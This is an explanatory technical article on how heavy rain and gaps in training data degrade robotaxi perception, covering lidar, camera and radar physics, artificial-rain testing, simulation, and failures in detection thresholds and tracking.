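# Robotaxi perception failures in heavy rain and from incomplete training data

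## The parts of a robotaxi and how they reach a decision

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human responsible for the driving. Passengers book one through an app, and some models have no steering wheel. Waymo (2026), the American market leader, reports nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving in more than ten cities. Amazon's Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Tesla launched its two-seat Cybercab in Austin the following month, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, operated in 27 cities worldwide by May 2026, according to Electric Vehicle Web's *We check out the Apollo RT6 autonomous taxi approved for Level 4*.

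A robotaxi has sensors, on-board computers, driving software, and the brakes, steering and motor that the software commands. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox's own text reprinted by CleanTechnica, divides the company's software into five functions. Localization works out where the car is. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with type, position and speed. Prediction, planning and control then turn that list into movement. Other makers divide the software slightly differently, but any self-driving car has to perform the same functions.

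### A cyclist on a wet street

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet city street, and a cyclist is riding 40 metres ahead in the same lane at 18 km/h. If neither changes speed, the car reaches the bicycle in about four and a half seconds.

A robotaxi's decision starts with its sensors, and each kind measures something different. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so the cyclist appears as a small cluster of points in three dimensions. Radar uses the echoes of radio waves to measure both distance and closing speed. A camera records colour and texture, such as a red rear light or a dark jacket, but doesn't measure distance directly. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) describes the same roles for the sensors on Zoox's car, where cameras also read traffic signals and road signs. Rain degrades all of these sensors,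 but not equally.

Sensor fusion combines the readings into one estimate of the scene. Localization adds a stored map to that estimate. According to an older Robot Report account of Zoox's software, the company's map holds speed limits, intersection layouts and the positions of traffic signals. With the map, the software can place the cluster of points in the car's own lane rather than on the pavement.

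Detection marks part of the sensor data, fused or still separate, as an object and outputs a box with a position and a size. Classification then labels the box with a type, in this case "cyclist". One neural network often does both in a single pass, but they can go wrong separately. The type matters a good deal for the later steps because a cyclist may swing out around a parked van, while a bicycle chained to a post will not.

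Tracking then links the boxes from successive moments into one continuing object. A single camera image shows where the cyclist is, but measuring her speed and direction takes a series of images. Tracking is the last step of perception, and after it the list has an entry equivalent to "cyclist, 40 metres ahead, 18 km/h, same direction".

Path prediction uses that entry to estimate where the cyclist may go. In the version of Zoox's software that The Robot Report described, the system redrew the scene as a flat image with about 60 channels of information about the surrounding road users. A neural network turned the image into a probability distribution over each road user's possible paths. The system predicted about eight seconds ahead and updated its predictions every tenth of a second, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. For this cyclist, the network would likely assign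 most of the probability to riding straight on and some to swerving around the van.

The planner uses the weighted predictions to choose the car's path and speed, which may mean slowing down, staying back, or passing with a wide gap. The controller then converts that choice into brake pressure and steering angle.

Zoox adds a separate collision checker between planning and movement. It uses its own perception and algorithms to test whether the planned path is safe, and it can intervene if the path is not. It could catch a cyclist whom the main software missed. However, Zoox's description mentions no separate sensors for the checker, so a wet lens might affect both systems.

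Tesla's design makes these hand-offs less distinct. Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026) describes it as an end-to-end neural network, meaning one system trained to turn camera images into driving commands. The network still does the same jobs, but an engineer who later wants to check whether it detected the cyclist may not find a clear list of detected objects.

A robotaxi does all the computing between sensor and brake on board, so it can brake for a bicycle without an answer from a data centre. NVIDIA, which supplies Zoox's processors, describes an on-board system that fuses raw sensor data in real time. Baidu's RT6 carries two computing units with a combined capacity of 1,200 trillion operations per second.

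### Training a detector and setting its threshold

Engineers train a detector on labelled examples. People draw boxes around the objects in many recorded images or lidar scans and name each object. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes and names closely match theirs. The detector works best on scenes that resemble the examples. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

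In use, the detector gives each possible object a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software discards everything below a confidence threshold. Suppose a cyclist scores 0.42 through the spray, and the reflection of a tail light in a puddle scores 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the software discards both, and the cyclist becomes a miss, or false negative, which is a real object that the perception software does not report. With a threshold of 0.3, it keeps both, and the car may brake hard for a puddle and risk being hit from behind. A threshold of 0.4 keeps the cyclist and discards the reflection. But if heavier rain lowers the cyclist's score to 0.33, below the reflection's, no threshold can do both. Changing the threshold then only trades misses for false alarms, so engineers need better sensor data or a better-trained detector to separate the two objects again.

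### Where the car may drive, and what happens when it cannot

Makers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. Its current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms* (2021). One of its terms is the operational design domain (ODD), which means the conditions, including weather, in which an automated driving system has approval to operate. The standard, as quoted by ACT Research, defines these as the conditions under which a system "is designed to function", so the maker initially sets the limits. According to Axios, the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely determine when their cars are safe enough.

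Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a document for police and fire crews, describes an operational design domain (ODD) that covers all public roads, day and night, in light and moderate rain, fog and snow. Tesla does not intend the cars for heavy rain, flooding, icy roads or hurricane-strength winds. The plan does not give the rain rate, in millimetres per hour, at which "moderate" rain becomes "heavy", so an outsider cannot tell from it exactly when a car should stop working. More detail may be hard to get, because Tesla has told California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services, that an ODD may contain trade secrets. Waymo has publicly applied a weather limit by suspending its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*.

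The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip safely. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) from Motional, a robotaxi developer that Hyundai backs, distinguishes this state from the minimal risk manoeuvre, the automatic driving that gets the car there. On Motional's cars, software monitors start the manoeuvre when they detect a fault. Under Tesla's plan, a car caught in extreme weather pulls over and parks at the nearest safe stopping place, and support staff can then recover the car or its passengers.

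How safe the stop has to be is less clear than the name implies, and a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the condition "ambiguous" in its title. A car parked at the kerb poses a very different risk to a cyclist coming up behind than a car stopped in a traffic lane. The 2021 revision of the standard also added a "failure mitigation strategy", which could include stopping in place with the hazard lights on, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021).

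In remote assistance, human staff advise a vehicle over a network without steering it. CleanTechnica contrasts this with remote driving, in which a person outside the car takes over the whole driving task. Zoox's remote staff closely fit the definition of remote assistance. When the car requests help in a complex situation, they can approve or suggest another route, but the car remains responsible for every driving decision. Tesla's plan goes further by allowing a representative to move a stopped car remotely. Neither company's remote staff would be involved in braking for the cyclist, because the braking would be over before anyone had read the request.

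### Sensor suites with and without lidar

Most robotaxi makers combine lidar, radar and cameras. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek. Waymo says it can use fewer cameras because the new ones, built around a 17-megapixel sensor, are better. Its short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software can accurately measure the distance to objects in the camera images. Waymo expects lidar and radar to compensate when rain or dirt limits a camera's view, and the cameras have built-in cleaning systems.

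Zoox uses the same three types and adds microphones and long-wave infrared cameras, which detect heat and so may help with spotting a person in dark clothing at night. Baidu's RT6 has 38 sensors: eight lidars, six radars, 12 cameras and 12 ultrasonic sensors for short distances. Baidu's 2022 press release gives the same total, although a Baidu slide deck, Pan (2021), gives "over 40". Baidu appears to be keeping lidar, since the manufacturer RoboSense (2026) announced in March that it would supply the lidars for the next generation of Apollo Go cars.

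Tesla relies on cameras. Its plan for first responders lists a camera suite and sound detection on the Model Y robotaxi, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the Cybercab as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, defended this choice in February 2026, saying that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," according to Tesla North. He said the cameras already capture enough information and the difficulty is extracting it. Tesla also believes its approach will scale faster and more efficiently than one with many sensors.

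Elluswamy may well be right in clear conditions, but his argument is weaker in rain, because a film of water over the lens removes information before it reaches the image sensor, and software cannot recover it. Tesla partly concedes this for its consumer cars. In *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, it warns owners that dirty cameras and rain can affect performance, and that the self-driving features may become unavailable if something blocks a camera. A car with lidar and radar has other measurements to fall back on, but Waymo's cars have both as well as cameras, and Waymo still took them off the road before the Bay Area storms. Most of these descriptions come from the companies themselves or their suppliers, and the number of sensors on a car is a poor measure of how well it detects a cyclist in a downpour.

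### Three kinds of failure

Suppose now that the robotaxi hits the cyclist, or comes close to it. The chain could have broken in three quite different ways.

The perception software may have failed to detect the cyclist, leaving her off the list of objects. Prediction, planning and control can then all work as intended while the car continues at 50 km/h. A recall notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), describes this type of failure in 105 Zoox driving systems, whose software might not detect heavy smoke and so might let the car enter an area of low visibility.

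The software may instead have detected her but misclassified her as a fixed object, put her in the wrong lane or predicted the wrong path. An error in speed alone can be enough. If tracking puts her at 36 km/h instead of 18, the planner calculates that the car will reach her in ten seconds, when it will actually take four and a half.

The car may also have responded badly or late even though the software had everything right about the cyclist. The planner might have chosen too little braking, or the command might have taken too long to reach the brakes. Late remote help is not a perception failure either, as when a car correctly detects a blocked road, stops in a traffic lane and waits there for a remote worker's answer.

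A missed detection calls for better sensors, more varied training data or a different threshold, none of which will help a planner that brakes too gently. But it is often unclear from the car's movements alone which failure occurred. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. Either poor planning or a wrong estimate of the lane's position could produce such a turn, so Zoox had to analyse the event to find the root cause.

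To sort such cases, an investigator needs the car's internal record showing whether the cyclist was on the list, from what moment, and with what type, position and speed. A detector may pick her up only when she is five metres away. A detection that comes too late for braking to prevent the collision counts as a miss here, even though she was eventually added to the list.

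## What heavy rain does to lidar, cameras and radar

Detection can fail before any software runs if too little light or radio energy from the cyclist reaches the sensor. Rain interferes with this signal because drops fill the air between the car and the bicycle, water collects on the sensor's window, tyres throw up spray, and the road and the cyclist's jacket reflect differently when wet.

Researchers usually relate these effects to the rain rate. A rate of one millimetre per hour (mm/h) puts one litre of water on each square metre of road in an hour. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) treats 16 mm/h as heavy rain. Rates above 50 mm/h are rare even in the tropics, according to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). A large robotaxi fleet is still likely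 to encounter them occasionally.

Weihmayr and colleagues call attenuation, the weakening of a signal as it travels through rain, the primary effect. Everything else, such as drops on the sensor or a wet target, is a secondary effect. Attenuation can be calculated with fairly simple formulas, while the secondary effects mostly have to be measured.

### Sorting the faults by cause

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by root cause. Their five categories are hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults, the last being combinations of the others. Most of what rain does is environmental, but not all of it:

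| Category | Fault | What the water does |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Rain | Scatters light and weakens radio waves at the lens or cover |
| Environmental | Condensation | Blurs camera images and disturbs the radar signal |
| Environmental | Wet ground | Removes lidar echoes from the road |
| Environmental | Clutter | Hides real radar targets among echoes from rain and road |
| Environmental | Water ingress | Short-circuits the sensor, which may fail completely |
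| Hardware | Enclosure fault | Gets past a worn seal and scatters light inside a lidar |
| Synergistic | Broken lens with condensation | Enters a crack and distorts the image |

The repair depends on the cause. A wet lens works normally again once wiped, but a lidar with a worn seal may stay degraded after the weather clears. Software faults can also matter in the rain. The taxonomy has no rain-specific entry for them, but it lists firmware that wrongly discards valid detections, which would include a filter that removes valid detections along with raindrop echoes.

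Possenti and colleagues use "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. Under that standard, a lidar that loses range in a downpour has no fault, because it is working as built. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from sensors that work correctly but not well enough for the conditions.

### Lidar

A lidar's laser pulses are infrared, often with a wavelength of 905 nanometres. The sensor needs an echo strong enough to stand out from the noise in its receiver. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, calculate the strength of the echo as:

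P = ρ · exp(−2αR) / R²

Here ρ is the share of the light that the target reflects, R is the target's distance, and α (the extinction coefficient) measures how quickly rain removes light from the beam. The R² applies even in dry air, because the reflected light spreads out on its way back. The exponential accounts for the rain, with a factor of 2 because the light passes through the rain twice.

The extinction coefficient grows with the rain rate r:

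α = 1.45 · r^0.64

The result is in decibels per kilometre, and experiments agree with it to within 25%. Doubling the rain rate raises α by only about 56%, since the exponent is below one. Heavier rain has bigger drops, and a big drop blocks less light than the same water split into small ones.

#### A cyclist in a dark jacket

Suppose the cyclist from the previous section, 40 metres ahead, wears a dark jacket that reflects 10% of the laser light. The 10% is an assumption, since fabrics vary a good deal. Kilic and colleagues set the weakest usable echo at 0.9/R_max², which is in effect the echo from a target of 90% reflectivity at the sensor's maximum range, R_max. They use a maximum range of 120 metres for the Velodyne lidar in one of their datasets. With that range, the jacket's echo in dry air is exactly at the limit.

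At 50 mm/h, the formula gives an α of 17.7 decibels per kilometre. Dividing by 4,343 converts this to 0.0041 per metre, the unit that the exponential needs. Solving R = 40 · exp(−0.0041R) then gives a maximum range of about 35 metres. The cyclist is now out of range, and the car has to get about five metres closer before the lidar can detect her.

A wet jacket shortens a lidar's range further, independently of the drops in the air. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) explains that a thin film of liquid makes a surface look darker and weakens its diffuse reflection, the light it scatters in all directions. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that soaking halves the jacket's reflectivity to 5%.

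| Rain rate | α (dB/km) | Range, dry jacket | Range, soaked jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm/h | 0 | 40 m | 28 m |
| 16 mm/h | 8.6 | 37 m | 27 m |
| 50 mm/h | 17.7 | 35 m | 25 m |
| 98 mm/h | 27.3 | 33 m | 24 m |

In this example, soaking the jacket reduces the range by 12 metres, even with no rain in the air. The heaviest rain in the table reduces the range for a dry jacket by only seven metres. A cyclist who has been out in the rain for a while could therefore be harder to detect than you would expect from the rain rate alone.

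A robotaxi's main lidar probably has a longer range than the old Velodyne. If its maximum range is 300 metres, like that of the lidar in Possenti and colleagues' test data, it would detect the same dry jacket at 100 metres in clear air and at about 74 metres in 50 mm/h rain. It loses a larger share of its range than the Velodyne because its light passes through more rain, but it would still detect the jacket well beyond 40 metres.

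#### How the formula compares with measurements

The 2021 survey calls the power a lidar loses to scattering by raindrops almost negligible. It also cites an experiment in which a laser range finder in a home-made rain simulator measured a significant drop in reflected intensity at 40 and 95 mm/h. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) cites an experiment in which the intensity and range readings of a stationary, low-cost car lidar changed enough above 10 mm/h to estimate the rain rate. These findings are compatible with the table, where the loss is small in ordinary rain and grows steadily.

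Weihmayr and colleagues tested lidar and radar in artificial rain at CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. They placed an adult pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres and recorded five seconds of data at each, with rain rates of 0, 16 and 98 mm/h. They counted the dummy as detected by lidar only if it produced at least ten recurring points on average. They also recorded the same rain without the dummy so that they could subtract the raindrops' echoes.

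The calculated attenuation needed only a small correction to fit the measurements. For lidar, the correction factor is 1.06 in one of the paper's tables and 1.16 in another, so secondary effects added about a tenth. That estimate may be too low for a street, because the car and the dummy both stood still and no traffic threw up spray.

#### Echoes from the drops

Raindrops also produce echoes. Water reflects only about 2% of the light that strikes it head-on, but a drop close to the sensor can still return a strong echo. In LISA, the laser beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre, so a drop 3 millimetres across and two metres away covers a quarter of the beam. By LISA's formulas, that drop's echo is about 28 times as strong as the echo from the dry jacket at 40 metres in 50 mm/h rain. If the drop is more than about five metres away, the jacket's echo is stronger.

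If a lidar records only the strongest echo of each pulse, this drop produces a false point two metres ahead of the car and removes a real point from the cyclist. Kilic and colleagues describe both scattered points near the sensor and matching gaps in the target. A lidar that also records later echoes is more likely to keep the point on the cyclist.

Valentina Donzella, who led lidar tests in simulated rain at the University of Warwick, described the same false detections in an April 2022 feature in Autonomous Vehicle International. She said that in heavier rain, a lidar that can detect objects 100 metres away would detect only nearby ones, with much more noise. The range equation predicts a smaller loss, perhaps because it leaves out most of the secondary effects.

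Spray behaves more like fog than like rain. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) attributes fog's strong effect on lidar to droplets about as small as the laser's wavelength, which scatter the light heavily. Spray droplets are usually bigger than that, but a given amount of water still blocks more light when it is split into smaller droplets. Splitting 2-millimetre drops into 0.1-millimetre droplets multiplies their total cross-section by 20. Spray from a lorry on a wet road can therefore hide a cyclist from the lidar even after the rain has stopped.

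#### Water on the window and the road

Water on the lidar's window weakens the pulse on its way out and on its way back. If a film blocks a fifth of the light each time, 64% of the light remains, and the 40-metre range falls to 32 metres. Separate droplets may do less harm. The lidar maker Ouster told Autonomous Vehicle International that water droplets on the sensor do not obscure its signal, partly because of the size of its light-collecting aperture. This is plausible because light can reach a wide aperture around a small drop, but Ouster has a commercial interest in the claim.

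Dry asphalt is rough and scatters some laser light back to the car. Standing water is smooth, so most of the light it reflects goes forwards, away from the sensor, leaving a gap in the lidar's measurements of the road. Possenti and colleagues attribute these missing ground echoes to absorption by the water, which also causes such gaps.

Sometimes a pulse reflected off a puddle hits another object, such as the back of a van, and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so it places a mirror image of the van below the road surface. Software can delete points below the road if it can locate the surface, but the puddle has also removed the echoes needed to do that.

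### Cameras

A camera relies on light from the scene instead of emitting its own signal. To detect a cyclist, it needs a difference in brightness or colour between her and the background. Raindrops in the air reduce this contrast by scattering other light into the camera's line of sight.

Possenti and colleagues' fault-simulation software includes a standard formula, V = 3.912/α, for visibility, the distance at which only 2% of the original contrast remains. Raindrops are much larger than the wavelengths of both visible and infrared light, so the α from the lidar example is a fair approximation for a camera too. At 50 mm/h, visibility is a little under a kilometre, and the cyclist at 40 metres keeps about 85% of her contrast. Spray and mist would lower both figures.

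Falling drops alone are therefore unlikely to hide a cyclist at city distances. Water on the lens is a bigger problem. Each drop bends light like an extra lens, and because it sits too close to be in focus, it smears part of the image. A drop 4 millimetres wide and 2 centimetres in front of the camera's opening spans about 11 degrees of the view, while a cyclist 60 centimetres wide spans less than one degree at 40 metres. The drop can blur the cyclist into the background, though it may not block her completely because some light passes around it.

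#### A water-jet test on ordinary cars

In 2021, researchers at the American Automobile Association (AAA) fixed a high-pressure water jet to the roofs of cars with driver-assistance systems and aimed it at the windscreen in front of the camera. The cars hit a stationary target vehicle in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and lane keeping was ineffective in 69% of runs at 72 km/h. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, no car warned that its performance had deteriorated.

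The test is hard to convert to a rain rate because a jet aimed at the windscreen puts water in front of the camera but leaves the air, the target and most of the road dry. The cars also used production driver-assistance systems, which a robotaxi maker would not rely on. Still, the test suggests that a wet windscreen may be enough to cause a collision when the camera is behind the glass.

#### Wipers and cleaning systems

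Josh Van Wynsberghe, an AAA engineer, also pointed out that in heavy rain a passing wiper blade can briefly block the camera and make the car lose track of the lane markings. Many robotaxi sensors sit outside the windscreen and need their own cleaners, like those on Waymo's cameras. Zoox began testing in Seattle in 2021, partly because the wetter climate would help it check the hardware that removes water and debris from its sensors.

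A cleaning system can do little about condensation on the inside of a cover. On the outside, if drops land faster than the cleaner removes them, the view is clear only for a moment after each pass. A useful measure would be the share of time the lens stays clear at a given rain rate and driving speed, which can't be determined from a list of installed wipers or air jets.

#### Glare from wet roads

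Wet asphalt reflects headlights, traffic signals and low sun towards the camera. A bright enough reflection saturates the image sensor, meaning the affected pixels reach their maximum value and record no further detail. A cyclist in front of that patch may not be visible in the image. A tail light's reflection can also appear as a second, upside-down tail light on the road, like the puddle reflection in the previous section.

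Dark clouds also reduce the light reaching the camera. To compensate, the camera needs either a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, or more amplification, which adds noise.

#### Thermal cameras

Glare affects thermal cameras, like the long-wave infrared ones on Zoox's car, much less than ordinary cameras. Phil Magney, founder of the testing company VSI Labs, said in Autonomous Vehicle International that thermal cameras work well in challenging conditions, but he gave no detection range or rain rate. Rain probably reduces their performance somewhat, because it cools the outside of a cyclist's clothing, bringing it closer to the background temperature, and because even a thin film of water blocks most long-wave infrared light. Thermal cameras can't sit behind an ordinary windscreen, so the car's wipers don't keep them clear.

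### Radar

Car radar usually works at around 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. It can detect a cyclist only if the cyclist's echo is stronger than both the radar's own noise and the echoes from everything else nearby.

Rain in the air weakens a radar's signal about as much as a lidar's, although engineers often describe radar as the sensor that copes best with rain. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* uses a rain formula from the International Telecommunication Union, as do Possenti and colleagues. The formula has the same form as the lidar formula, with coefficients that depend on frequency. With Weihmayr and colleagues' coefficients, radar loses about 30 decibels per kilometre at 98 mm/h and lidar loses about 23. Radar loses more because its wavelength is close to the size of a large raindrop.

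Neither loss is very large over city distances. At 50 mm/h the radar formula gives about 19 decibels per kilometre, so a signal that travels 40 metres to the cyclist and 40 metres back loses 1.5 decibels, or roughly 29% of its power.

The same loss of power also reduces radar's range less than lidar's. A radar wave spreads out on the way to the cyclist and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, and moving slightly closer recovers a lot of signal. A radar that could just detect a target at 100 metres in dry air would still detect it at about 84 metres in 50 mm/h rain, compared with 74 metres for the lidar in the earlier example.

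Radar also avoids the loss of fine detail that drops on a lens cause in camera images, because it mainly has to register returning echoes. In the CARISSMA tests, the dummy counted as detected with one recurring radar point, while lidar needed ten.

#### Clutter and a wet cover

Clutter means unwanted radar echoes, such as those from raindrops or the road. The CARISSMA radar was designed to keep only recurring detections, which should remove most raindrops. At 98 mm/h, it still reported more points than expected on the dummy at distances up to 15 metres. Weihmayr and colleagues attribute the extra points to the heavy rain, so a higher count does not necessarily mean better detection. A radar could report similar points where there is no pedestrian.

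A wet road can also create ghost targets by reflecting radar waves, as walls and guard rails can. If a wave reaches a cyclist by way of one of these surfaces, its echo arrives late and from the wrong direction, so the radar may show a second cyclist who isn't there.

The radar's plastic cover, or radome, is transparent to radio waves when dry. Water on it reflects and absorbs part of the signal on the way out and back, which weakens the return from every target behind the wet area, at any distance. Even a heavy shower weakens the return from a target 40 metres away by only a decibel or two, so water on the cover could easily matter more than rain in the air. The loss depends on the thickness of the water film, which varies with the cover's shape and coating and the airflow over it.

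#### The cost in detail

A radar's long wavelength also limits its resolution. The width of a beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With an antenna 10 centimetres wide, a 3.9-millimetre wave gives a beam about 2.2 degrees wide, or around 1.6 metres across at 40 metres. A cyclist and the parked van beside her could merge into one echo. Laser light has a wavelength about 4,300 times shorter, so a lidar can form a much narrower beam with much smaller optics.

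The lidar used by Possenti and colleagues has a horizontal resolution of 0.2 degrees, or 14 centimetres at 40 metres. Their radar, a large rotating model, has a resolution of 0.9 degrees, or 63 centimetres at the same distance. In heavy rain, radar may therefore detect that something is ahead and moving at 18 km/h, but often can't show whether it is a bicycle. The software still needs a camera or a lidar for that, and the rain may be degrading all three sensors.

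### Making rain for tests

Natural rain is unpredictable and rarely falls at a constant rate, so researchers produce artificial rain in test halls. They spray water from overhead nozzles and adjust the rate by changing the flow, the combination of nozzles or the number of spray layers. CARISSMA's indoor rain area measures 50 by 4 metres. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a maximum of about 104 mm/h for CARISSMA's rain system and list settings of 30, 50 and 80 mm/h at Jtown in Japan. PAVIN, a French platform, can produce fog as well as rain.

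The rain rate set at a test facility can differ considerably from the rate that actually falls. Xia and colleagues cite measurements by the research project ROADVIEW at two of these sites. At CARISSMA's outdoor rain field, a setting of 50 mm/h produced an average of 31.2 mm/h, and a setting of 10 mm/h produced 8.7 mm/h. At PAVIN, a setting of 175 mm/h produced 139 mm/h, while the lowest setting, 17 mm/h, produced slightly more than intended, at 19 mm/h. If a sensor passes a test labelled 50 mm/h in only 31 mm/h of actual rain, the result overstates its tolerance.

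Artificial rain can also be uneven. Weihmayr and colleagues found an outlier at 15 metres, attributed it to an irregular patch of rain and left it out of their calibration. In another experiment, described by Xia and colleagues, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h, the heaviest setting. The experimenters had changed the nozzles between settings, which altered the size and spread of the drops. In a further experiment, at 20 to 40 mm/h, echoes were weaker in heavier rain, but the number of points did not clearly change. Results from different halls are therefore hard to combine into one curve of lidar performance against rain rate.

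#### Rain in simulation

Simulation avoids the plumbing. LISA takes a lidar scan from dry weather and recalculates each point as if it were raining:

1. It calculates the target's weakened echo from the range equation.
2. It scatters drops at random along the beam, with sizes typical of the chosen rain rate, and finds the drop with the strongest echo.
3. If both echoes are too weak to detect, it deletes the point.
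4. If the drop's echo is stronger than the target's, it moves the point to the drop.
5. Otherwise it keeps the point, weakens its intensity and adds a small random error to its distance.

Distance error grows as the echo weakens toward the noise level, so a cyclist who returns a faint echo shows up as fewer points, with less accurate positions. To save computing time, LISA models one drop at a time, although several drops close together could combine into one strong echo. It also does not model wet windows, soaked jackets, puddles or spray.

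Kilic and colleagues compared a lidar scene in 35 mm/h of rain, simulated by LISA, to a real rainy scene from Waymo's public dataset. Both had fewer points and shorter visibility than a dry scene, but the researchers could compare them only visually because they showed different streets. Detection software lost considerably more accuracy in LISA's simulated rain than in Waymo's real rain, though the rain rates may also have differed. A proper test would need the same objects in the same positions in both dry weather and natural rain, and the researchers knew of no public dataset with such pairs.

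Possenti and colleagues' software has 94 routines that imitate faults in camera, lidar and radar recordings. It applies the range and attenuation formulas where it can, but its four severity levels, from mild to extreme, do not correspond to measured damage. For example, a "severe" wet lens has no known equivalent rainfall rate in mm/h.

#### Does artificial rain match natural rain?

Artificial rain can match the rate of natural rain but have drops of the wrong size and speed. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. Xia and colleagues found that the artificial rain in their test facility contained too many small, slow drops. Small drops block more light for the same amount of water. Slow drops stay in the air longer, so the lidar beam hits more of them at the same rain rate.

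The researchers measured drop size and speed at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They then compared the rain along six straight paths through the area with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China. They scored each path's realism by how closely its mix of drop sizes and speeds resembled natural rain of similar intensity, with 1 as a perfect match. They also calculated an equivalent rain rate for each path, an average weighted towards its more realistic points.

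| Path | Average rain rate (mm/h) | Equivalent rain rate (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

All six paths were nominally set to "drizzle" and lay within a strip narrower than most traffic lanes, but the wettest had almost two and a half times as much rain as the driest. Its rainfall nearly reached the 16 mm/h that the CARISSMA team classed as heavy.

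The researchers then placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the lidar's echoes with recordings of the same type of lidar and dummy in natural rain. On paths II and III, the number of points and their brightness were near or below the bottom of the natural range, as expected from too many small, slow drops. On path V, the dummy returned too many points, even though its drops were the most realistic. The team therefore widened the uncertainty for these paths and preferred IV and VI, which had steadier rain and more natural lidar readings.

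Artificial rain can therefore substitute for natural rain, but only on carefully chosen paths and with a stated margin of error. The evidence comes from one facility at its drizzle setting, and the natural samples stop at 20 mm/h, so it doesn't show how closely the 98 mm/h rain at CARISSMA resembles a real cloudburst.

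## How detection software fails on rain-degraded data

In heavy rain, the detection software receives fewer lidar points from a cyclist and a blurrier image of her than on a dry day. Whether she stays on the car's list of objects depends on the confidence score the detector gives her and on how the tracker handles moments when that score is too low.

### From a weak signal to a broken track

A lidar whose points are 14 centimetres apart in both directions at 40 metres gets at most about 50 points from a cyclist 60 centimetres wide and 1.7 metres tall at that distance. The actual number is lower because some pulses pass between the wheels and the frame. PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, sorts the points into narrow vertical columns and computes a score from the pattern in neighbouring columns. If rain removes half the points, some columns become empty, the pattern looks less like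 the cyclists in the training data, and the score falls. Blur lowers a camera detector's score in a similar way, because the edges of a wheel or a jacket spread over many pixels and produce a weaker response in the network.

In heavy rain, the detection software's confidence score for a cyclist varies from scan to scan because the raindrops are in different places each time. If the confidence threshold is 0.5 and six successive scans produce scores of 0.56, 0.48, 0.53, 0.44, 0.39 and 0.52, the software keeps the first, third and sixth detections and discards the rest.

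A tracker usually requires several detections before it treats an object as real, so that a single false echo doesn't make the car brake. If it requires three in a row, the cyclist in this example never gets a track. When each scan independently has a 90% chance of detecting an object, three consecutive scans all detect it 73% of the time, but that falls to 12.5% when the chance per scan is 50%.

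*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a test of an air jet for camera lenses. The detector had to find a pedestrian in three consecutive frames. It succeeded 100% of the time in dry weather, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain with the jet on. If the frames were independent, 8.3% would correspond to detecting the pedestrian in about 44% of single frames. The true rate is probably lower, because drops stay on the lens from one frame to the next and failures tend to occur in consecutive frames. These figures are a rough guide at best, since they come from one experiment in December rain.

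If the cyclist already has a track, the tracker can bridge a short gap in detections by moving her box forward at her last known speed. Suppose it stops after five missed scans, which is half a second at ten scans per second. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. If she swerves around the parked van during the gap, her next detection may lie too far from the predicted position, in which case the tracker starts a new track as if she were a different cyclist.

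A new track has no history from which to calculate speed. If each detection places the cyclist with a typical error of 30 centimetres, two detections a tenth of a second apart give her speed with a typical error of 4.2 metres per second, or 15 km/h, when she is riding at only 18 km/h. Fitting a straight line through ten detections cuts the error to about 1.2 km/h, but whenever a track breaks, the estimate has to start again. Trackers limit the damage by assuming a plausible starting speed, and radar helps by measuring closing speed directly, though it can't directly measure her sideways movement. The path predictor also loses the slight drift towards the middle of the lane that might have indicated the swerve. After a brief miss, the software can therefore detect the cyclist again but misjudge her speed or path.

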